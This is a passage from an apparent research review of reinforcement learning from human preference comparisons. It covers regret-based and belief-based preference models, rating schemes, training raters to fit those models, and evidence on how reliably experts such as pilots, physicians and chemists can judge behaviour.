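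Selecting labels by high agreement did not work well either. After the first round, Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or a random 100. For walking, the normalised returns were 0.56, 0.49 and 0.87 respectively. The random selection also did best for standing, while the pairs with the most agreement did slightly better for running. People probably agree most on obvious pairs, and a reward model trained only on those learns little about close calls. Discarding every pair that a panel of pilots disagreed on could cause the same problem.

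### What the raters knew about the score

The raters in these experiments were usually told what the benchmark rewards. Christiano and colleagues told them that a simulated cheetah should move right as fast as possible. For a robot arm reaching towards a dot, they told raters that staying at a middle distance throughout the clip was better than being near for part of it and far for the rest. Atari raters also had to play the game for five minutes before they started rating.

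Christiano and colleagues also adjusted the reward functions to suit the raters. The original robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Raters cannot see torques in a video, so the researchers removed those penalties, and the human labels then had to match only the visible part of the original reward.

These comparisons therefore test how well people apply a rule someone else has put into words. Human and oracle labels were nearly equal on the simulated robots, but that is weak evidence of how well a pilot would do when rating approaches by feel.

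There is also little evidence on whether raters' expertise changes the result. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithms on people other than their authors, and none of those gave enough demographic information about the participants. In Muslimani and Taylor's own experiment, a computer science background did not significantly affect how well the method worked. But only three of the 16 participants came from outside computing, and judging whether a pendulum is pointing up takes almost no expertise.

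## Why do people's comparisons differ from an oracle's, and can this be corrected?

An oracle adds up the reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. People also seem to consider what a clip is likely to lead to, how good the agent's decisions were and what it is likely to do next, and their answers can change with the wording of the question. Researchers have tried to correct for this by fitting reward models with more realistic assumptions about how people choose, and by training people to answer the way existing models assume.

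### Judging a clip by where it leads

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. An oracle prefers the first clip because it contains no penalty, whereas the scrape loses the car a few points. The researchers suspect that most readers would prefer the second.

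The reward collected within a clip is its *partial return*. The usual form of the Bradley-Terry model, $1/(1+e^{-(R_1 - R_2)})$, depends only on the partial returns $R_1$ and $R_2$ of the two clips.

Knox and colleagues replace partial return with regret. A policy's regret is its shortfall from the best policy, and a clip's regret is how much the agent's actions during the clip reduced the return it could have achieved. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip with partial return $R$ is

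$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return the agent could still collect from state $s$ onwards. The rater tends to prefer the clip with the lower regret:

$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}$$

In a simplified version of a game that these researchers used, a van makes a delivery on a grid. The van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point the first time it collects each coin, and gains 50 points for reaching the destination. It starts six moves from the destination, so its best possible score is 50 − 6 = 44 points. One clip shows the van driving three moves away from the destination and collecting two coins, while the other shows it driving three moves straight towards the destination.

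| | Detour for coins | Straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Best return still available | 41 | 47 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

The partial-return formula predicts that a rater will choose the detour 88% of the time, while the regret formula predicts that she will choose the straight route 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues tested the formulas on 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They first learned the game's rewards as sums of money and practised driving the van. Regret predicted their choices better than partial return did, and reward functions fitted using regret led to better policies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports four later experiments in games without randomness. Among people given no special instructions on how to choose, regret correctly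 predicted 56% to 73% of answers, and partial return 49% to 60%.

Regret also helps explain the reward shaping in Enduro. If the cars in two clips start in equally good positions and neither scores a point, the clip whose car ends in the better position has lower regret.

The two formulas agree if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and if actions have predictable results. When raters compare whole flights, as in the aircraft study, they don't have to guess what happens next. But those flights began at random positions, so a pilot might prefer a difficult approach flown well to an easy one flown carelessly, even if the easy one lost fewer points. Starting both flights from the same position would remove this source of disagreement.

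### What regret-based labels can reveal

A rater's comparisons can show whether a gamble is worth taking if the rater ranks decisions, but not if they rank outcomes without error. In an example by Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns nothing, and a risky one has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. Someone who ranks decisions prefers the safe action when the prize is 9 points and the risky one when it is 11, even if the clip shows the gamble failing. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of such comparisons is enough to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, whether or not the rater makes random errors.

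Regret also solves a problem with tasks that can end early. Comparing partial return between clips of equal length does not determine the absolute level of the rewards, which in these tasks can reverse the goal. The jet should land promptly if it loses a point for each second in the air, but stay up as long as it can if it gains one. Knox and colleagues found that the partial-return method failed badly in their delivery games without a workaround for this problem.

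The regret formula assumes, however, that raters recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues note that this is less realistic when raters have less expertise, so we might expect the assumption to hold better for pilots than for a crowd. Even for pilots, it is demanding. To judge a control input by its regret, a pilot needs a good idea of what the best policy would achieve from that position, and in a task without an oracle, anyone, including the pilot, may not know this.

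The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because $V^*$, the best achievable return from each state, depends on the reward function being learned and changes whenever the estimated rewards do. Knox and colleagues approximated $V^*$ on a grid of 100 cells with a simple reward function, which is far easier than approximating it for a jet. Contrastive preference learning, a method by Hejna and colleagues, avoids the calculation by training the policy directly on preference labels, on the assumption that the labels reflect regret.

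Using the wrong formula doesn't always ruin the policy. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm is designed for partial return. The algorithm then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and uses this as the reward. The best action scores zero and every other action scores less, so a policy that maximises the learned reward can still be optimal. But the learned reward may not work if the task changes. If the destination moves to the other side of the grid, turning left may no longer be right, although the true reward for reaching the destination is the same.

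### Judging by what the agent can do

The regret formula gives the rater perfect knowledge of how well the task could go after the clip ends. A real rater has only her own expectations. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), by Marklund and Van Roy, proposes that people add these expectations to the reward they see. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) writes the model as

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(R_1 + V(s^1_{\text{end}}) - R_2 - V(s^2_{\text{end}})\right)}}$$

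where $V$ is the return the rater expects after each clip. Two pilots might value a safe landing equally but disagree about whether a steep descent will lead to one. Their labels would differ although their goals are the same. Marklund and Van Roy show in theory that a computer can still infer a rater's goals, whatever she believes.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) focuses on raters' beliefs about the agent's ability. Suppose a tight turn onto the runway is worth 10 points if the agent flies it well and −90 if it makes a mistake, while a wide turn is always worth 6. A perfect agent should make the tight turn, but an agent that makes a mistake one time in ten would average 0 points from it and should make the wide turn instead. The tight turn is the worse choice once the chance of a mistake exceeds 4%. A rater who overestimates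 the agent may therefore teach it something that only a better agent could do safely.

In their model, the rater imagines a policy $b$ that the agent will follow after training. She judges an action by its *advantage*, the expected return from taking that action and then following $b$, minus the expected return from following $b$ throughout. Leaving out discounting and the rater's error rate, the formula is

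$$P_{\text{belief}}(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_{\sigma^1} A^{b}(s,a) - \sum_{\sigma^2} A^{b}(s,a)\right)}}$$

If $b$ is the optimal policy, this is the regret formula. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can produce from the available clips. If the rater's valuation of one action in one state differs from the ideal by $\delta$, they prove that

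$$J(\pi_\delta) \ge J(\pi_{\text{ideal}}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ideal}}$ and $\pi_\delta$ are the policies trained under the ideal belief and the mistaken one, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.96$, an error of 2 points could cost up to 50. The loss is that large only if the agent keeps returning to the state where the rater was wrong. A landing jet rarely passes through the same position twice, so there the same error would cost about 2 points at most. The proof assumes single-step clips, error-free labels and a policy that obeys every label. Two errors in the same state can also add up, if the rater undervalues the best action and overvalues a rival.

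Dandekar and colleagues then simulated raters with different beliefs. The agent crossed a small grid with a goal worth 200 points and cliffs that cost 200, and took a random action some of the time. The simulated rater assumed either the true rate of random actions or another one. The table gives the average returns of the trained agents:

| Agent's random actions | Rater assumes none | Rater assumes the true rate |
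|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

The researchers conclude that assuming an optimal agent is often a mistake. But in these results, that assumption did best at the two lower rates and fell only slightly behind at the two higher ones. Being too pessimistic about the agent did more harm. When the agent made no random moves but the rater expected them, the average return fell from 7.92 to between 1.71 and 3.49.

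Their experiment with people tested whether beliefs about an agent affect labels. Participants recruited online compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Before the comparisons, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. The researchers analysed 46 participants per group, out of 259 in total, and used only the answers in which people were extremely confident.

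People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

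Raters' comments after the videos suggest that the crash lowered their opinion of the car's ability. It may also have reminded them that crashes are bad, which would produce the same preference for caution. The experiment shows that labels can shift, but it didn't train an agent on them to test whether the shift improves a policy. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of labelling. A flight instructor makes this kind of adjustment when she accepts a tight turn from an experienced pilot but not from a student.

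### Training people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's answers fit the formula. In their first experiment, they showed people the partial return or the regret of each clip. This requires the true reward function, so the experiment only tests whether people can be influenced at all.

In a more practical experiment, people were taught to work out one of these quantities. They practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12, before labelling 50 more. In another experiment, people received the same training but then labelled pairs from a different game, with a spaceship instead of a van. The simplest change was to the wording of the question. A neutral group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while others were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

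The table shows the percentage of answers that each formula predicted correctly, first without and then with the intervention:

| Intervention | People per group | Aimed at partial return | Aimed at regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
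| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing people the quantity and training them in the same game both had clear effects. Rewording the question helped only with partial return. In a further experiment with tunnels that sent the van to random places, neither rewording significantly improved the formula's accuracy.

Regret training did not carry over to the new game, perhaps because people were tired. People trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at an average of 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 for those trained on the simpler partial return. They also had less room to improve, since regret already described most people's answers before training.

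The researchers also fitted reward functions to the labels and counted how often the resulting policy was near-optimal, which they defined as closing at least 90% of the gap between random behaviour and the best policy. Most interventions in the games without randomness made near-optimal policies more frequent. The exception was partial-return training in the same game. The researchers suggest that too few clips ended early, so the labels were not enough to tell whether finishing the delivery was worthwhile.

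These results are less certain than the low p-values suggest. The significance tests count individual labels, but in most of the experiments each group's labels came from only nine or ten people, and labels from the same person are unlikely to be independent. The researchers also removed people who misunderstood the game. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the neutral group and 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

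### Does this improve the judgement or only the label?

People can be taught to give the expected answer without becoming better judges. Those who had learned to choose by partial return rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for those who had learned regret. Some of the first group were evidently labelling against their own opinion.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. Someone can think the straight route is better and still correctly report that the detour earned more points. If the computer interprets the answer as a report of points, that label is more useful than an honest opinion that the computer misinterprets. The researchers also considered whether the interventions had simply taught people more about the rewards. If so, the labels should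 have fitted both formulas better, but each intervention mainly improved the fit to the formula it targeted.

This defence works well for a game with known rewards. The participants had learned the value of every coin and roadblock, so after training they calculated a score much as an oracle does. A pilot has no such set values for handling quality. Asking her which clip has the higher "score so far" only helps if she can separate how well the flight has gone so far from how well she expects the rest to go. The intervention also can't correct a mistaken standard. If she overvalues smoothness, she will probably do so whether the question is about outcomes or decisions.

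Training raters with feedback is also risky without an oracle, because somebody has to decide which practice answers are correct, and pilots may learn to reproduce that person's taste. Feedback about how to compare clips is safer than feedback about what makes good flying. For instance, researchers could correct a pilot for considering what happened after a clip ended, without telling her how much a rough touchdown should count. Regret seems the better target for experts, because people already tend to judge that way and agree with the rule when they learn it, but it requires the formula that takes more computation.

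### Ratings instead of comparisons

A rater can also score one clip at a time. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let people put each clip in a class such as "bad" or "good". Their method rescales the predicted returns so that the worst rated clip is at 0 and the best at 1, then divides this range into classes. For a clip with rescaled return $x$, the probability of class $i$, which runs from $b_i$ to $b_{i+1}$, is

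$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(x-b_i)(x-b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(x-b_j)(x-b_{j+1})}}$$

where a larger $k$ means a more consistent rater. With two classes that meet at 0.5 and $k = 10$, a clip at 0.8 has a 95% chance of a "good" rating. The computer moves the boundaries so that the share of clips in each class matches the rater's own answers. A strict instructor who calls only a tenth of clips good therefore gets a higher boundary than a lenient one.

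White and colleagues had 20 people with no prior knowledge of the simulated robots each spend 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. Participants gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, but each comparison covers two clips, so they got through more clips per minute when comparing. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Participants found rating less demanding and less frustrating, although they liked the two methods equally.

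Results varied widely between people, which the average doesn't show. On one robot, an agent trained on one participant's ratings scored below −10, while nearly all the others scored above 20. White and colleagues report the three best participants separately, and for them ratings consistently came out ahead. But researchers can identify the best raters this way only when they know the true reward.

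More rating classes let a rater make finer distinctions but are harder to use consistently. When one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. With simulated raters, the best number depended on the task.

Close to the optimum, when every landing is "good", two-class ratings no longer show which landing is better, but comparisons still can. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and switching to comparisons later. This would suit pilots, who could quickly reject the hopeless early flights and save their effort for the fine distinctions.

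### Ties, explanations and demonstrations

Other changes to the question give raters more ways to express what they know. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, 2023) reviews several. Letting people decline a comparison can reduce the number of wrong labels. Wilde and colleagues replaced the choice between two clips with a slider that let people show how strongly they preferred one. People found it slightly harder to use, but the computer learned significantly more from their answers. Guan and colleagues asked people to mark the part of the image that mattered, which took little extra effort and reduced the number of labels needed. A pilot could similarly mark the moment when an approach went wrong, so the computer wouldn't have to infer it from hundreds of other labels.

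Longer clips show the rater more of where the behaviour leads, so she has to guess less, but they are also harder to remember. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues warn that two long clips shown at the same time may be too much to take in. If the clips are shown one after the other, people may favour whichever they saw last.

People can also show or tell the agent what to do. In an experiment by Bignold and colleagues, university students who advised the agent on its actions gave more and better feedback, and for longer, than students who evaluated its behaviour. Demonstrations can supply an initial policy, which comparisons then refine, as they did for the Atari agents.

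### Tired, distracted and confused raters

Some errors are unrelated to how people value behaviour. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe raters who repeat the same answer to finish quickly, misunderstand the task or browse other websites while they work. The order of the pairs also matters, because a mediocre landing may look good after a series of crashes. In 2023, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how fatigue affects this kind of labelling. In other labelling work, higher pay has tended to increase the number of labels but not their quality.

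Researchers usually deal with careless raters by excluding them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded the answers of 19 of 49 people in their training experiment and 33 of 60 in the experiment that reworded the question. Dandekar and colleagues excluded 113 of 259 people after quality checks. A project with six pilots would have too few raters left if it excluded people at these rates. It would do better to work with the pilots in person, where misunderstandings are easier to correct, and to keep sessions short.

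Quality checks also need pairs with a known answer. Without an oracle, the answer is known only for obvious pairs, such as a car that stays on the road and one that hits a guardrail. These pairs can show that a pilot has stopped paying attention, but not whether she can tell a good landing from an excellent one. Repeating some pairs later in the session would at least show whether her answers are stable (see "How well can experts rate behaviour?").

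### Have experts tested any of this?

None of these experiments used professionals whose trained judgement was the only standard. The delivery games and the driving study used people recruited online. The "expert" in the rating study was one of its researchers, and the comparison between that person's ratings and preferences is based on a single run of each method per robot.

The evidence from people is strongest for the regret formula and for training in a game with known rewards, because in both cases researchers also measured the resulting policies. A small study provides similar support for ratings. Matching a rater's beliefs to the agent's ability has improved policies only in simulation, and only when the agent was quite unreliable.

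Experts could respond differently from online participants to all of these remedies. Pilots should be better at recognising a good decision, which would make the regret formula fit them more closely. But they also know what human pilots find difficult, and may penalise a manoeuvre that would be risky for a person but easy for a computer. An instructor who has marked landings the same way for twenty years may also keep doing so, whatever question they are asked.

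## How well can experts rate behaviour?

The case for expert raters assumes that experts can recognise good work even if they can't say why it is good. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first, the nurses could not explain how. Interviewers then discussed particular cases with them and identified a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses with this skill could usefully compare two infants without writing down a formula.

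As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt no less certain afterwards.

### Agreement and accuracy

*Reliability* is how closely ratings agree with each other, whether they come from different raters or from one rater asked twice. *Validity* is how closely ratings agree with what they are meant to measure. Researchers can measure reliability in any task by having several people label the same pairs, but they need correct answers to measure validity, and these are not available in a task without an oracle.

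It is tempting to infer validity from reliability. If two pilots each pick the better approach with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that they agree is

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If they agree on 90% of pairs and do better than chance, each must be right about 95% of the time.

But suppose the pilots all trained at one school, whose standard favours the worse approach in 30% of pairs. Each pilot follows the standard 95% of the time and departs from it at random in the other 5%. Two of them still agree on about 90% of pairs, but each is right on only $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05$, or 68%. If their mistakes were independent, two pilots with that accuracy would agree on just 56% of pairs. The shared error makes the panel look much more accurate than it is, and collecting more labels from these pilots does not remove it.

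Judging well is also a different skill from performing well, and is sometimes easier. Kahneman and Klein note that the chess champions Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own, but weaker players could recognise that an idea was sound when led through it. Raters may therefore be able to teach an agent things they could not do themselves, although a rater watching a short clip has nobody to explain the behaviour.

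Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, found evidence that skill at performing can also make competition judges less accurate. They draw on adaptation-level theory, according to which people judge things relative to the level they are used to. A pilot who is used to excellent landings might find all of an agent's early attempts equally bad and miss differences that a student pilot would notice.

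### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied the successful decisions of firefighters and other professionals. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a situation reminds the expert of what they learned from similar ones. It can develop only if the environment is regular, with stable links between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and if the expert has long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

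A regular environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where good bets win more often in the long run. Long-range political forecasting lacks this regularity, and experienced forecasters do no better at it than people who read the newspapers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches proved correct because he did not wash his hands between patients and so infected them.

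*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of the review, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges showed expertise, while clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors performed poorly. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some activities and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. Shanteau also found that experts are better at judging things that stay still, which suggests that a jet in motion is harder to judge.

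Flying only partly meets the conditions. A pilot who descends too steeply finds out within seconds, and she learns from thousands of landings which approaches tend to end badly, so we have good reason to trust her predictions of how a clip will end. She gets much less feedback about whether a style of landing wears out the undercarriage, because mechanics discover the wear long afterwards. She can't learn from outcomes how much smoothness is worth relative to speed, so on that question she can learn only what her instructors and colleagues approve of.

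Surgeons see bleeding at once, but an infection may appear days later and a tumour may return after years, often when another doctor is treating the patient. Surgeons can therefore probably judge technique better than the benefit to the patient.

Long-term treatment offers the worst conditions of the three. The result arrives late, has many other causes, and never shows how the same patient would have done on a different drug. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the people in 8, with no difference in the other 65. If someone can eventually record the outcomes, fitting a formula to them looks more promising than asking doctors which of two treatment histories is better.

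### Examiners grading pilots

Airlines rely on examiners' judgement to license crews, so they have reason to measure it. In *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues had 28 examiners at Delta grade the same 25-minute video of a crew in a simulator. The crew lost an engine during take-off, broke off an approach in poor visibility, and tried again with little fuel and a tailwind. The examiners marked whether the crew had met each of 29 criteria, such as considering the maximum tailwind when choosing a runway. In the reference answers, supplied by the people who developed the criteria, the crew met 23 and missed six.

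The average correlation between two examiners' marks was 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The examiners matched the reference on 79.6% of criteria, about the same as the 79.3% (23 of 29) they would have matched by ticking every box without watching the video. They did learn something from watching, since they credited 83% of the criteria the crew had met and only 32% of those it had missed. But overlooking about a third of the crew's failures is a serious weakness in examiners whose job is to find them.

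Experience made no visible difference to how well the examiners' ratings matched the reference. The examiners had flown commercially for 8,523 hours on average. Those with more hours than the median matched the reference on 79.9% of criteria, and those with fewer on 80.4%. Longer service as an examiner did not help either.

Goldsmith and colleagues note that the grading sheet was new and that some examiners misread the criteria. But they suspect that much of the disagreement was real, because each examiner's overall grades were fairly consistent with their detailed marks. The examiners all watched the same video, yet their overall grades for two of the three parts of the flight ranged from "unsatisfactory" to "above average".

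How well examiners agree depends partly on what they are asked to rate. Brannick, Prince and Salas (2002), in *The Reliability of Instructor Evaluations of Crew Performance*, had two trained instructors rate 45 helicopter crews on a simulated mission. The instructors agreed well about how a crew had handled a particular event, such as icing, but poorly about general qualities such as decision-making. This suggests asking pilots which jet coped better with a gust instead of which flew better. But somebody must first list the events that matter, and comparisons were supposed to avoid this.

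The most clearly defined parts of flying may not need a human rater. Baker and Dismukes give the example of a steep turn in which the pilot must stay within 100 feet of the target altitude and 5 knots of the target speed. A program can check both limits. Researchers would want experts for the less clearly defined parts, where agreement is harder to reach.

*Reliability of CRM Evaluations*, which concerns ratings of crews' teamwork and technical skill, lists a higher figure, an agreement index of 0.85 for instructors' overall technical ratings at a regional airline. The index measures how tightly the ratings cluster, so it can be high even if instructors give every crew much the same grade. A reward model learns nothing from a rater who does that.

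Experts can agree on a grade without agreeing on the reasons. In Weber, Roth and colleagues' *Um estudo empírico sobre a avaliação do desempenho de pilotos*, three pairs of airline captains assessed pilots on video. Some gave the same reasons for different grades, and others gave different reasons for the same grade. *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings* describes considerable variation in the ratings that 92 airline pilots gave using a standard form, and a follow-up in which 18 pilots explained their ratings aloud. The researchers concluded that there were good reasons for the variation. Two pilots who prefer the same landing for different reasons could therefore disagree when the agent tries something new.

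### Doctors grading procedures

Ratings of medical skill tend to be more consistent, although the studies are small or the tasks are well defined. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, two raters scored 18 anaesthesiologists managing simulated emergencies. The raters' scores correlated at 0.69 for behaviour and 0.57 for technical performance.

One of the two raters was more lenient. Eight of the doctors dealt with both a toxic reaction to a local anaesthetic and a haemorrhage. The lenient rater gave them average technical scores of 4.5 for the toxic reaction and 6.5 for the haemorrhage, while the strict rater gave 2.6 and 4.6. The raters differed by 1.9 points on each emergency, but both scored the haemorrhage 2.0 points higher. Comparisons can help because asking which performance was better removes the difference in leniency and keeps the judgement the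 raters share.

Clear definitions also help. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, reviewers examined 430 deaths of surgical patients for mistakes in areas such as communication and decision-making. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89 for whether such a mistake had occurred and 0.69 across all four kinds of mistake. The form they used had been refined after an earlier trial, and agreement rose on five of six measures after the refinement. But the reviewers knew the patients had died, and hindsight could lead several of them to blame the same innocent decision.

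Some research suggests that raters don't need to be surgeons to judge operations. In *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) trained a surgical robot using rankings computed by a program, and considered where real rankings might come from. They cite evidence that untrained people can assess surgical skill quickly and accurately from recordings, and a study in which untrained people's ratings of basic exercises with a surgical robot correlated highly with experts' ratings.

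If that holds more widely, crowds could label basic skills far more cheaply than surgeons can. A high correlation with experts is evidence of reliability, but both groups may be responding to the same visible signs, such as steady hands, without being able to tell how the patient will do. The correlation is also weak evidence that crowds can make close comparisons between two good surgeons, because differences between beginners and skilled operators alone can produce a high correlation.

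### Chemists comparing molecules

Medicinal chemists rely heavily on intuition to choose which compounds to make and test. Their work closely parallels preference-based learning with experts. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) showed chemists at the drug company Novartis two molecules at a time and asked them to imagine an early search for a drug and pick the one they would follow up. The researchers deliberately kept the question vague to get a gut feeling.

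Nine chemists in a first trial round and 14 in a second each judged the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeated pairs that tested consistency. Kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. With two options chosen about equally often, those values mean that two chemists agreed on about 70% and 66% of pairs. *The Human Factor* (Páez Franco, 2024) cites similar agreement, 73%, for the labellers who trained OpenAI's language models.

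When the chemists saw a pair again, their kappa with their own earlier answers was about 0.6, which corresponds to 80% agreement. (The paper also reports raw self-agreement averaging about 90%, which is hard to reconcile with that kappa.) The 80% figure lets us roughly separate carelessness from differences in taste. If each chemist has a settled preference on every pair and departs from it at random 11% of the time, she will agree with herself on about 80% of repeats, and two chemists with identical preferences will also agree on about 80% of pairs. The chemists agreed with each other on only 70% of pairs in the first round and 66% in the second, so on this assumption their settled preferences differed on about 17% and 23% of pairs, respectively.

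This calculation assumes that all pairs were equally hard and that no chemist remembered a pair from earlier in the session. Remembering pairs would make the chemists look more consistent than they were.

Disagreement of this size could affect training. If the chemists' consensus were the standard, each chemist would depart from it on about 18% to 22% of pairs. Bewley and colleagues' aircraft agents began to do markedly worse at an error rate of about 20%. In Páez Franco's simulations, reversing a quarter of the labels significantly reduced performance at landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. In a simple pendulum task, it did so only when the pairs were chosen at random.

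Choung and colleagues considered the agreement good enough to continue. They collected more than 5,000 further labels from 35 chemists, showed each pair to only one person, and treated the group as "a single labelling oracle". A neural network trained on these labels predicted the chemists' choices moderately well, scoring just above 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its predictions were still improving when the last labels were added.

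There is less evidence that the chemists were right. The network's scores separated approved drugs from a random sample of computer-generated molecules, but Choung and colleagues acknowledge that much of this may be because the approved drugs were larger. They left tests on particular drug projects to future work. Such tests are possible in principle, since a compound eventually succeeds or fails. They would show whether chemists who agree with their colleagues also choose better compounds.

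### What chess and Go could show

Chess and Go players once had only expert judgement for deciding which of two unclear positions was better, but programs can now check those judgements. Chess engines play far better than any person, and endgame databases give the exact result for every position with up to seven pieces.

Researchers could show chess masters two positions, ask which is better for White, and compare their answers with a chess engine's. They could also train an agent on the masters' labels and use the engine to measure the agent's regret. The masters would rely on judgement acquired over years, as pilots would have to, whereas the raters in most benchmark experiments apply a scoring rule they were given.

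Chess also meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Its rules never change, every game ends in a clear result, and masters have practised for about 10,000 hours. Kahneman and Klein cite research estimating that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. In an early study by Adriaan de Groot, grandmasters generally spotted the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often did not consider the best ones.

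That is good evidence that masters can recognise strong moves, but less direct evidence of how accurately they compare two nearly equal positions, a skill needed in the last stage of training. A player's rating is not conclusive evidence of this skill either, because it measures success against other people, who may misjudge the same positions.

Experts can share a mistaken idea even in Go, a game with fixed rules, clear results and centuries of study. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the program AlphaGo made a move that professional commentators at first suspected was a mistake. The move proved strong and AlphaGo won the game. If those commentators had been labelling short clips of its play, their labels might have trained AlphaGo to avoid the move. One move is not enough to estimate how often experts make such errors. Go players could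 correct their idea because the game has a winner, but pilots who share a mistaken idea of good handling have no equivalent result to check it against.

If chess masters could not compare close positions accurately in a test, there would be little reason to expect pilots, who get poorer feedback, to do better. A good result would be less informative, because researchers would still have to find out whether pilots were as accurate.

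### How experts can look better than they are

Raters can seem reliable when a study gives them easy comparisons. In *Learning curves and long-term outcome of simulation-based thoracentesis training for medical students*, ten evaluators used a 21-item checklist to score students practising draining fluid from around the lungs. The reliability was 0.989, which is almost perfect. But the evaluators scored only four performances, the first and second attempts of two students who had both improved a great deal.

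The individual scores can be turned into comparisons. All ten evaluators scored both second attempts above both first attempts, so all 40 of these comparisons appear correct. Comparing the two students at the same stage is harder. Ten of those 20 comparisons are ties, and in the other ten the evaluators split five to one on the first attempts and three to one on the second.

A panel of pilots can also agree on 90% of pairs overall but just 55% of the close ones, if 80% of the pairs are easy and the pilots agree on 99% of those. Late in training, when most of the agent's landings are good, nearly all the pairs are close. Researchers who measure agreement on early flights may therefore greatly overestimate the quality of the labels that matter for reaching a near-optimal policy.

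Confidence is also a poor guide to the quality of a judgement. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when the information in front of them is consistent, whether or not it is any good, and that they can't tell from the experience of making a judgement whether it comes from skill or from a rule of thumb. They add that people in professions with clear feedback and personal consequences for mistakes, such as engineers, seem more aware of the limits of their expertise. Pilots may belong in that group. Even so, giving more weight to a pilot's confident labels will amplify her mistakes wherever the cues are consistent but misleading.

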